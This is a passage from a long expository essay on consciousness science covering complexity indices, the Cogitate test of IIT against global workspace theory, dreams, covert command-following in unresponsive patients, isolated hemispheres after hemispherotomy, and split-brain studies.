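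The likely cause is that neurons in the sleeping cortex tend to fall silent for a moment after they have been active. These silences, called OFF-periods, interrupt the effects that one area would otherwise have on another. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) reported that similar silences disrupt communication in the brains of unresponsive patients, even though the patients are not asleep.

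General anaesthesia produces similar changes, and it also shows that strong synchrony between brain areas does not guarantee experience. When propofol makes someone unconscious, some measures of how closely activity in different areas is linked can rise. Generalised seizures are a more extreme example, in which huge numbers of neurons across both halves of the brain fire intensely and in step, and the person typically loses consciousness.

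Shannon's formula helps explain why so much activity might achieve so little. If a thousand neurons always fire together, the group has only two possible states and can carry at most one bit at any moment. A thousand independent neurons could carry a thousand bits, but nothing would integrate them. According to IIT and the older ideas it grew from, experience requires a system between these extremes, whose parts affect one another but still do different things.

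This also makes the sleeping cortex a poor example of abundant information exchange without experience. Information exchange, as defined here, requires one part's state to affect another's, and such effects decline in deep sleep. The sleeping cortex is still a good example of active tissue without experience, but the cerebellum is better evidence that abundant information exchange can occur without it.

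### The perturbational complexity index

Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned Massimini's method into a single number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers calculate it in six steps:

1. They deliver a magnetic pulse to one spot on the cortex and repeat it, typically 150 times or more.
2. They record the brain's electrical response with 60 electrodes during the first 300 milliseconds after each pulse, and average the results. Activity that has nothing to do with the pulse tends to cancel out.
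3. They use a model of the head to estimate which parts of the cortex produced the signals.
4. They mark each part at each moment with a 1 if the pulse caused a statistically significant response there, and with a 0 if it didn't. This gives a large grid of digits, with a row for each place and a column for each moment.
5. They compress the grid with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files. The algorithm counts how many distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the grid.
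6. They adjust the result for the proportion of 1s, so that a response does not score highly just because it covers a large area.

If the grid has L digits, a proportion p of them are 1s, and the algorithm finds c distinct patterns, then

PCI = c log₂ L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A long random grid would score about 1, and a very repetitive one would score close to 0. This miniature, with invented digits for three areas over eight moments, shows the kinds of response that the index separates:

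| State | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 01101000 | 00110101 | 00010110 |
| Asleep, weak pulse | 11000000 | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| Asleep, strong pulse | 01111100 | 01111100 | 01111100 |

The second row is easy to compress because almost nothing happens outside area A, and the third because B and C repeat A. Only the response in the first row is both widespread and varied. In one of Casali's volunteers, the index was 0.51 awake and stayed below 0.25 in sleep, both when a weak pulse produced a local response and when a strong pulse produced one that spread across the cortex.

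#### Healthy volunteers and patients

Casali's team analysed 208 recording sessions from 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with severe brain injuries. Some of the recordings came from earlier studies, including Massimini's.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
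| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Awake but unresponsive (vegetative state) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from minimal consciousness | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked in | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Every healthy volunteer's waking score was higher than every score from sleep or anaesthesia. The locked-in patients, who were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, scored as high as healthy people. Minimally conscious patients show occasional signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Their lowest score was 0.32 and the highest score among unresponsive patients was 0.31, a much narrower gap than in the healthy volunteers.

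Casali described the study as hypothesis-generating. The next step was to fix a threshold and apply it to new patients, which Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) did in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, with a reference group of 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. According to Lutkenhoff (2020), the group supplied 540 sets of measurements. The group included people who were conscious but cut off from their surroundings, either dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine.

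A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. That result is impressive, but Casarotto and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 150 people, so it probably overstates the index's accuracy somewhat. Even in a new sample of 150, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2 per cent.

They then tested 81 patients who could not communicate. The index exceeded the threshold in 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients, a sensitivity of 94.7 per cent. It also exceeded it in 9 of the 43 patients diagnosed as vegetative.

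Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same threshold. The analysts did not know the patients' diagnoses. The index detected 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, or 92 per cent, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to nearly 100 per cent. Four of the 11 unresponsive patients also scored above the threshold.

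Those high-scoring patients may have experiences that they cannot express, or the index may be wrong about them, and no independent test can settle which. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month follow-up results for three of the four. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. Three patients are too few to support either explanation, and a conscious patient may not recover.

The index was not closely related to behaviour. Unresponsive patients with high and low scores did about equally well on the standard bedside examination, and minimally conscious patients with more complex behaviour did not score significantly higher on the index than other minimally conscious patients. The groups were small, but these results, together with those from the locked-in patients, suggest that the index measures something other than the ability to act.

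#### What a high score means

The index is only a proxy for Φ, and a network can score highly on one but not the other. Suppose a signal enters a feed-forward network with many branches and delays. Its parts could respond at different times and in different ways, producing a pattern that is hard to compress, but Φ would be 0 because no signal feeds back. The threshold of 0.31 therefore applies only to human brains, not to a computer or a lattice.

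Barrett and colleagues think the results support a weak form of IIT, on which integration and variety correlate with consciousness in particular circumstances, such as human sleep. The results do little to support the strong form, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every physical system. Barrett and colleagues add that global workspace theory can arguably explain the same findings. If the connections that broadcast information across the brain stop working in deep sleep, a pulse will no longer produce a widespread and varied response.

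Sleep and anaesthesia remove both integration and goal-directed behaviour, so they can't show which loss matters. Dreams and ketamine are more useful because they leave experience in place without much behaviour.

### Broadcast and ignition

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which holds that conscious contents are the ones the brain broadcasts. Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into the global neuronal workspace theory, which adds an account of how the brain broadcasts them.

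The workspace consists of neurons with long connections that link distant areas. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) places it in higher sensory areas, the parietal cortex and especially the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that contributes to planning. Several contents compete for entry. A faint or unattended sound may affect a few processes and then fade. If a signal is strong enough, or attention favours it, the workspace neurons and the sensory areas excite one another, and activity rises suddenly across the whole network, which is called ignition. The winning content also suppresses its rivals, which is why only one or a few things are conscious at a time.

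The suddenness comes from feedback. Suppose a signal goes round a loop ten times. If each round multiplies it by 0.8, it shrinks to about a tenth of its original strength, but if each round multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about sixfold. A slightly stronger stimulus can therefore have a much larger effect, though inhibition eventually stops the growth.

On this theory, the purpose of integration is control. If you see a glass sliding off a table, broadcasting lets you reach for it, shout a warning and remember it later, all using the same information. If each process had its own private copy of the facts, the brain might do several incompatible things at once. On IIT, by contrast, usefulness helps explain why integrated brains evolved but is not part of what experience is.

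This connection offers some support for Schwitzgebel's condition about goals, because a content counts as broadcast only if other processes can use it. It also suggests why a seizure might abolish experience, since the activity spreads widely but contains nothing that memory, speech or planning could use. The cerebellum would lack experience because it sends corrections to the workspace without being part of it. However, these explanations require only that processes can use the content, and a system could meet that requirement without an overall goal.

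### The Cogitate experiment

IIT and workspace theory both fit the evidence from sleep, so their supporters needed an experiment for which the two theories predicted different results. The Cogitate Consortium brought them together with neutral researchers to design one. They agreed beforehand what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure, and published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

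Ferrante and colleagues report results from 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, which shows where activity occurs, and recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures its timing from outside the head. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds in one of three orientations. They watched for rare targets, so most pictures required no response. This helped separate activity connected with seeing from activity connected with the task.

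| | IIT's prediction | Result | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain signals reveal what someone sees | Mainly the back of the cortex, with the prefrontal cortex adding nothing | As predicted | The prefrontal cortex as well | Found for the type of picture, but mostly not for its orientation |
| How long the signals last | As long as the picture | Found for some features, but not for the orientation of faces | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | First burst found, second missing |
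| Which areas synchronise | Areas within the back of the cortex, throughout the experience | Only brief synchrony | Sensory areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Absent on the planned measure, present on a second one |

The missing second burst is the most damaging result for workspace theory. The theory predicts that the workspace updates in a burst when a face appears, goes quiet while the person continues to see it, and updates in a second burst when the screen goes blank. A continuous experience could then depend on separate brain events. But none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed both bursts, although 123 responded to the start of a picture. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, argues that poor sensitivity cannot explain this, since the same method found responses to the end of a picture elsewhere in the brain.

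A blank screen may be too dull to win the competition for entry to the workspace, as a workspace theorist might argue, but the theory's supporters had agreed to the prediction. They have since published their own interpretation of the data.

The orientation result is harder to assess. The participants could presumably see which way each face was pointing. Researchers could decode the orientation with about 95 per cent accuracy from electrodes at the back of the cortex, but couldn't detect it from those in the prefrontal cortex. If the prefrontal cortex contained no information about the orientation, then either it isn't needed for that part of the experience or the participants were less aware of the orientation than we assume. But a few hundred electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the neurons there, so they could miss information carried by only a few neurons.

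For IIT, the main failure was the lack of sustained synchrony. The theory's supporters expected early visual areas to stay synchronised with areas that respond to faces or objects for as long as the person saw the picture. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief connections, and the evidence that these were absent later was often weak. One of the relevant analyses used electrodes in only four patients. The prediction about duration had more support, but it was still patchy, since activity at only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long a picture lasted.

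Defenders of both theories could accommodate these results by placing the relevant activity elsewhere in the brain or describing its timing differently. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment tested proposals about where and when that activity occurs, not the mathematics of Φ or the general idea of a workspace. It also used only pictures that people could see, so it didn't compare conscious with unconscious perception. It can't show whether a lattice has experiences, or whether a system needs goals to have them.

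The consortium did not declare a winner. It had devised two experiments, according to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, and these results come from one of them. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Researchers can generally interfere with particular circuits more precisely in animals than in people, but animals can't describe their experience, so researchers will have to infer it from behaviour.

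## Dreamers and cortex cut off from the world

A person who dreams of being chased may feel terror while lying almost motionless in bed and hardly responding to anything. Such dreams seem to show that experience doesn't require goal-directed responsiveness at every moment, but people who connect consciousness with action rarely claim that it does. Most of them make weaker claims, and dreams count against only some of these.

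### Why experience might depend on action

What someone experiences can depend on what they intend to do. For this reason, Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, rejects the common picture of perception as the mind's input and action as its output. Her example is a person with paralysed eye muscles who tries to glance to the right. The eyes don't move and the light falling on them stays the same, but the world seems to jump to the right. The usual explanation is that the brain adjusts for the eye movement it has just signalled. When the eyes don't move, this adjustment makes a still scene seem to move in the intended direction.

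Hurley's main subject is what makes several experiences belong to one consciousness. If there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that the bus is late, one person may have both, or two people may have one each. Adding "I" to the thoughts doesn't determine which, because two people can each think "I". Hurley concludes that either something outside the contents of the thoughts determines whether they belong together, or sometimes nothing does. Her candidates include persons, bodies, locations and facts about the brain, and she sees no reason in principle why the mechanism couldn't extend outside the nervous system. A single body with a single course of action would be a natural choice, but she doesn't argue for it in this lecture. In her example of the paralysed eye, the intention to move was enough to change the experience, which counts against requiring actual movement.

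The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker gave action a larger role in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). An animal has to work out what is around it, which of its needs is most urgent and what to do next, and each answer depends on the others. Merker argued that the upper brainstem brings these answers together, and that consciousness is how the brain does this. He pointed to children born with almost no cortex who still smile, cry and show preferences. On his view, a conscious brain needs the machinery for selecting actions but doesn't have to be acting.

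Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, also argue that consciousness has a practical function. It supports complex decision-making by giving a subject a survey of its body and surroundings, drawn from several senses. They therefore treat goal-directed behaviour as one sign that an animal is conscious. A 2022 paper, *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, applies the approach to unresponsive patients. It requires that a subject showing goal-directed behaviour can represent the consequences of its actions and knows that those actions will help to achieve its goal. Because the indicators are considered in combination, goal-directed behaviour is proposed as evidence of consciousness, not as a necessary condition for it. Even if consciousness has the function of supporting decisions, it could still occur without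 doing so, just as a smoke alarm can sound in an empty house.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth argues that the brain's basic goal is to keep its body alive by predicting and controlling conditions such as temperature and blood pressure. He thinks consciousness probably depends on this self-maintenance, which in living things extends down to the chemistry of individual cells and continues even when a person lies still with closed eyes.

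A defender of the goal condition could therefore require present behaviour, a capacity for behaviour, a history of behaviour, or the regulation of a living body. The available cases combine these differently:

| | Acting now | Could act if reconnected | Has acted in the past | Helps to regulate a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completely paralysed patient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
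| Surgically isolated hemisphere | No | Unclear | Yes, as part of a brain | No |
| Brain tissue grown in a laboratory | No | Probably not | No | No |

### Dreams, anaesthesia and paralysis

During a dream, the brain blocks most signals from the senses and inhibits the neurons that drive the muscles. Ketamine can isolate the brain even more thoroughly. Bayne, Seth and Massimini explain in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) that some doses block signals from inside and outside the body, allowing surgeons to operate, yet patients may have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences.

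Such experiences are common even in people who don't respond. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021) describes experiments in which 39 healthy men received one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, and 37 slept after sleep deprivation. The researchers woke them and immediately asked what they had experienced. Most of them reported experiences that their own brains had generated.

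These reports rely on memory, and some of the experiences might have occurred only as the person woke up. Brain recordings make this less likely as a general explanation. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong slow activity and weak fast activity during sleep predict that a person will report no dream. This would be hard to explain if dreams happened only on waking.

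Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which inflammation damages the nerves outside the brain, can disconnect people from the world while they are awake. Some patients lose all movement, including eye movement, and much of their sensation. Bayne and his co-authors note that the condition can look like brain death, although brain scans are normal and the limited electrical recordings show normal waking patterns or mild slowing. Some patients later remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

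Experience therefore does not require present behaviour. These cases do not rule out the other requirements, because all these people had acted before and could act again if their muscles and nerves recovered. Their bodies were still alive and largely under the brain's control. Even under ketamine, when the patient may feel nothing from inside the body, the brainstem still regulates it.

### Following commands without moving

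Some patients with severe brain injuries seem unresponsive but can follow instructions in their heads. An experimenter might ask them to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and then to stop. If a patient's brain activity changes in step with the instructions, the patient has probably understood them and kept to the task for several minutes.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, report such tests on 353 adult patients at six centres. Each patient had a functional MRI scan, an EEG (a recording of electrical activity from the scalp) or both.

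- Of 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed them in at least one of the brain tests.
- Of 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) did so in the brain tests.

The second result shows that the tests miss many people who can follow commands, so the true proportion in the first group could be higher than 25 per cent. But that group included minimally conscious patients as well as patients whom doctors had judged unconscious. The published percentages imply that about 28 of some 140 patients diagnosed as comatose or vegetative passed, or roughly one in five. *Can she hear me?* (2026) gives "up to 1 in 4" for vegetative patients, which seems a little high by comparison.

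The proportion also varied from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and the two kinds of test agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Differences between patients and methods probably explain some of this, but false positives may contribute too. In the preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran their own versions of ten published EEG methods on recordings from hospital patients who had received no commands. Seven of the methods gave positive results for at most 6.9 per cent of patients, and the other three for 14 to 23 per cent.

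The worst of the three methods compares the strength of brain rhythms during the task and at rest. Some of Bodien and colleagues' centres used a similar method, so their total may include patients who were not following commands. But the problem looks fixable. Gorenshtein and colleagues changed how the method estimates random variation, and its false positive rate fell from 22.9 to 0.8 per cent in a new group of patients. The revised method still detected nearly all the genuine responses in recordings from stroke patients who alternated between imagining a movement and resting.

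Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes a more recent study in which unresponsive patients in intensive care changed a computer tone through their brain activity, which researchers recorded with a standard EEG. The patients could both raise and lower the tone's frequency, according to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026). If they adjusted their brain activity in response to what they heard, this was goal-directed responsiveness in the full sense, with a computer in place of muscles.

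Covert command-following is thus good evidence that experience can continue without movement, but it doesn't show that goals are unnecessary. Researchers infer that these patients are conscious from evidence that they are pursuing a goal. A patient who has experiences but can't understand language or concentrate would fail the test, so the method could never find a case of experience without goals.

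### Islands of awareness

To separate experience from responsiveness more completely, researchers need brain tissue with no sensory input or motor output. Bayne and colleagues ask whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", which they define as a conscious stream or system that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. A patient who imagines tennis on request is not an island, because the request reached the patient's brain.

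They discuss three possible islands. One is a brain outside its body. Vrselja and colleagues used a machine to pump nutrients and oxygen through pigs' brains that had been removed up to four hours after death. Blood vessels and cells worked again for several hours, and the researchers detected some activity at synapses. They found no organised activity across the whole brain, but the fluid contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, so this is weak evidence about what the brains could have done without it.

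A brain that became conscious in this way would challenge the view that experience requires regulating a living body, because the pump would be doing much of the regulating. Seth could reply that the brain's own cells were still maintaining themselves. But the same is true of any living tissue, and requiring only that cells maintain themselves is very different from requiring goal-directed responsiveness in Schwitzgebel's sense.

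Another possible island is a cerebral organoid, a small structure, grown from stem cells, that resembles parts of a developing brain. Some organoids produce waves of activity that share features with those of premature babies. An organoid has never received sensory input or moved anything, so a conscious one would show that experience doesn't require a history of interaction with the world. Bayne and his co-authors leave open whether an organoid could be conscious. They also warn that measures developed for human brains might produce false positives or false negatives.

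Their remaining case is a human cerebral hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected and left in the skull. The main theories of consciousness require different things of it:

- On IIT, how conscious it was would depend on its Φ.
- On global workspace theory, it would need ignition across circuits that do the work of the frontal and parietal areas.
- On higher-order theory, it would need a working system for representing its own states.
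- On externalist theories, which hold that the physical basis of experience extends into the body and surroundings, it could not be conscious at all.

### A hemisphere disconnected by surgery

Surgeons perform hemispherotomies on children with severe epilepsy that starts in one side of the brain and can't be controlled with drugs. They cut the connections between the diseased cortex and the other hemisphere, the brainstem, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and the basal ganglia, which help to select movements, but they leave the blood supply intact. Seizures can no longer spread, and the child continues to talk, learn and play using the other hemisphere. The disconnected side can't control movement or speech, and it receives no sensory information, except sometimes about smells.

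Early brain scans gave conflicting hints about the isolated hemisphere's condition. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) studied two children whose isolated hemispheres still had coordinated networks of activity. A computer classifier matched this activity most closely to that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more children found that the isolated side had kept every network the researchers looked for, including one that is active when people daydream. But these networks can also persist in coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep, so finding them doesn't show that anyone is daydreaming.

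The perturbational complexity index would be more informative, but the magnetic pulses it requires carry risks in tissue prone to seizures. Colombo and colleagues instead analysed ordinary EEG recordings from ten children aged 2 to 11 at the first recording. Surgeons later disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and only the back part of one hemisphere in the other three. The second recording took place between about seven months and three years after surgery. The children were awake both times, and the researchers removed every stretch of EEG with epileptic activity.

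They used two measures. One was the strength of very slow waves, between half a cycle and two cycles per second. The other was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the strength of the activity falls as frequency rises. If P(f) is the power at frequency f, then approximately

P(f) = c × f^β,

where c is a constant and β is the exponent. If β is −1, activity at 10 cycles per second has a tenth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second. If β is −2, it has a hundredth. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, but it stays near waking values in ketamine dreams and in locked-in patients, which makes it more useful here than a measure that only tracks responsiveness.

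After surgery, slow waves became stronger and the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The opposite side showed no significant change in either measure. The researchers then compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children, whom another team had recorded awake and in the three stages of non-REM sleep, from N1 (the lightest) to N3 (the deepest).

| | Before surgery | After surgery |
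|---|---|---|
| Cortex that surgeons disconnected | Close to N1 | Between N2 and N3 |
| Same area on the other side | Closest to wakefulness | Closest to wakefulness |

A child could therefore be wide awake while the disconnected part of the brain was in a state resembling deep sleep, and this could last for years. The slow waves were smaller and longer than in normal sleep, and the cortex produced no sleep spindles, which are bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

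#### What the slow waves show

Slow waves are evidence against experience because they reflect the OFF-periods that disrupt communication in the sleeping cortex. Colombo and colleagues also think the waves in isolated cortex resemble a small, shallow type that predicts reports of no experience when researchers wake people from non-REM sleep. They conclude that the recordings are consistent with absent or reduced consciousness.

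That conclusion is suitably cautious, because non-REM sleep isn't always unconscious. In two studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from it reported a dream 34 and 45 per cent of the time, no experience only 28 and 22 per cent, and vague impressions the rest of the time. In the deepest stage, however, a larger survey found no experience in about 70 per cent of cases. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious.

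The recordings also came from 19 scalp electrodes, which can miss small areas of waking activity like those seen in some sleepwalkers. They lasted only a few minutes and didn't include sleep, so they can't show whether the isolated cortex changes state at other times of day.

Even if the isolated cortex has no experience, its lack of goals need not be the reason. Surgery also removes its input, its output and the signals from the brainstem and thalamus that keep cortex awake. The loss of those waking signals probably causes the slow waves, since the opposite hemisphere also lost its connections to the diseased side and did not slow down significantly. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* (2020) supports this explanation, because it found that cutting the main connection between the hemispheres doesn't by itself let one sleep while the other is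 awake.

It is also unclear what these signals from below the cortex do. Bayne and his co-authors distinguish two possibilities. The signals might only put the cortex into the right state, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation could replace them. Or the deeper structures might be part of what produces experience, as Merker's theory implies, in which case no amount of stimulation would make isolated cortex conscious.

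### Goals without output

Someone who thinks that experience depends on goals can accept all these findings. Schwitzgebel asks for organisation "in the service of" goal-directed responsiveness, and a system can keep that organisation when its output is blocked, just as a fire brigade is still organised to fight fires on a night without any. A dreamer who is being chased looks for a way out, and a patient who imagines tennis on request remembers the instruction and carries it out mentally. In REM sleep behaviour disorder, the normal paralysis of dreaming fails and people kick, punch or jump out of bed, apparently acting out their dreams. This suggests that the dreaming brain prepares actions even when paralysis blocks them.

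The reply is good, but it changes the condition. If goal-directed responsiveness means adjusting behaviour to circumstances, most dreamers have very little of it. The defender now has to count adjustments made entirely inside the brain, and risks counting every orderly process in a conscious brain as the pursuit of a goal. To avoid this, the defender needs to identify the relevant processes without first asking whether the person is conscious. The definition in *Indicators and criteria of consciousness* could be adapted to require that a brain represent the results of possible actions and use these representations to choose between them, even if it never acted on the choice.

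Experience that continued after those processes had stopped would count against the condition. Dreams are the most practical place to look for it. Some sleepers report only a colour, a sound or a still scene, with no story and nothing they were trying to do. Researchers could check whether the brain activity that normally accompanies evaluating and choosing was absent just before they woke these people. If it was, a defender of the condition could still appeal to the sleeper's capacity to choose, but would have to explain why an unused capacity should matter to the experience of a colour.

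An isolated piece of cortex could provide a more direct test. Three of the children in Colombo and colleagues' study had only the back of one hemisphere disconnected, so the isolated tissue did not include the frontal areas that do much of the brain's planning. Suppose stimulation could safely wake such a piece, and its activity then became as complex as a dreamer's. IIT's proponents would have reason to expect an experience there, whereas someone who thinks consciousness requires goal-directed organisation would have to deny it or identify a goal that the tissue's activity served. The tissue could not report an experience, and researchers have so far checked their measures of complexity only against the reports of people with much more of their brains connected.

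## Divided brains, joined twins and linked robots

A hemispherotomy cuts one hemisphere off from nearly everything. In a callosotomy, surgeons cut only the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Both hemispheres stay connected to the senses, the muscles and the deeper parts of the brain, so each can still respond to the world. The operation is a last resort for severe epilepsy, and its main effect on a healthy pair of hemispheres would be to reduce how much information they exchange. If some amount of exchange determines whether there is one stream of experience or two, studying these patients is a good way to look for that amount.

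### The classic tests

Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of the body. Visual information from the left of where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand and receives touch signals from it. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga used this arrangement to give information to one hemisphere at a time.

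Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, describes a typical test. A patient with closed eyes can name a comb held in the right hand, but not one held in the left. When asked to use the object in the left hand, the patient combs their hair. In another test, a patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" to the left of centre and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not explain why.

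Joe also played a guessing game between his hemispheres. Experimenters showed a digit to the right hemisphere, the left hemisphere guessed aloud, and the left hand pointed up or down until the guess was right. This looks like two people in conversation. But De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who disagree with each other about these patients, point out in their review *Split-Brain* that Joe may have known the digit all along but found it hard to say, and that the game may have helped him get the word out.

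Other findings never fitted well with the idea of two separate minds. Outside the laboratory, patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged. They can usually report a flash of light and its location anywhere in their field of view. If two tilted line segments appear on opposite sides, patients can tell whether the segments would meet if extended, although most can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same.

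### One mind with divided perception?

Yair Pinto and colleagues investigated these anomalies in *Split brain* (2017) by testing two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Neither could compare objects across the two halves of the visual field, as the classic account predicts. But both could report the presence of an object on either side, and they did far better than chance on its location, orientation and identity, whether they answered in words, with the left hand or with the right. This held even when they were highly confident of their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious subject.

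Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) object that the hemispheres may have been signalling to each other through the body, which is known as cross-cueing. If the right hemisphere sees an object on the left, it can move the eyes slightly or tense a muscle in the face, and the left hemisphere can feel the movement and use it as a clue. Cross-cueing needs little information when the patient knows the possible answers, since two bits are enough to pick out one of four objects. De Haan and colleagues describe two other possible explanations. Signals might cross through structures beneath the cortex that the surgeon did not cut, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side.

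None of these explanations settles how many subjects there are. Two subjects could coordinate their answers through cues, and one subject could depend on signals that cross deep in the brain. The results come from only two patients, so it is unclear how typical they are. Pinto later worked on two further experiments, reported in *Visual integration across fixation*. In them, a split-brain patient failed to combine the two sides of a scene automatically but could still do so deliberately. This fits either a single subject with divided perception or two subjects who have to make an effort to communicate.

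In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto estimates that the separated hemispheres communicate at "perhaps 1 bit per second", which he says is slower than a normal conversation. If he is right about this rate, and right that consciousness remains unified, a single stream needs less exchange between its halves than two people have in conversation.

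### A centimetre of fibres

More recent evidence comes from BT, a patient whose surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped when a nearby artery became congested. This left about a centimetre of fibres intact in the splenium, the rearmost part. On the standard map of the corpus callosum, the splenium carries visual information, while fibres further forward serve touch and other functions. BT should therefore have been able to combine what he saw on the two sides, but not what he felt.

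Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared him with three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Each task had a version that one hemisphere could do alone and a version that needed both. In the touch task, for instance, an experimenter touched one of the blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient indicated the same place with that hand or the other one.

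| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers seen on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Counting fingers seen on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Locating a touch with the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating a touch with the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
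| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT did as well on the versions that needed both hemispheres as on those that needed one. TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, but she could locate touches on it when she answered with that hand. She followed spoken instructions to make gestures with her left hand only 4 times out of 12, but copied the experimenter's gestures 9 times out of 9.

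Some of these comparisons are weak. Bekir and colleagues count NR as unable to name objects in his left hand because 3 out of 5 is not significantly better than guessing, but BT got only one more right. NR also made gestures and copied block patterns well with both hands. The touch task separates the patients much more clearly. Timing is another problem, since BT was first assessed 70 months after surgery and the others after 6 to 34 months, which gave him at least twice as long to adapt.

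Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), studied four patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and two whose corpus callosum had been partially cut. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, one of the partial patients still had about 62 per cent of the corpus callosum and the other, BT, had about 10 per cent. All six patients lay in a scanner without a task while the researchers measured how closely activity in different brain areas rose and fell together. In the patients with complete cuts, the two hemispheres were much less coordinated than in 100 healthy adults. In both partial patients, coordination looked almost normal.

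This evidence concerns function and doesn't show how many streams there are. The isolated hemispheres showed that coordinated networks can persist when nobody is likely to be having an experience. According to the subtitle of Fernandez's article, however, minimal connections "can unify consciousness". Michael Miller, a senior member of the team, more carefully asks whether unified consciousness is all or nothing, and whether it takes a critical number of fibres.

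#### How much is a centimetre?

A whole corpus callosum contains an estimated 200 to 250 million fibres, so the tenth that BT retains might contain 20 to 25 million. If each fibre carried 100 bits per second, which is a generous assumption, they would together carry at most 2.5 billion bits per second, a fortieth of what passes through one of the 100-gigabit cables in the earlier example. Hardly anyone thinks the cable makes one subject out of the two computers it joins. BT's fibres seem to matter because they run in both directions between areas that are already densely connected to the rest of each hemisphere, so information that crosses can spread almost anywhere.

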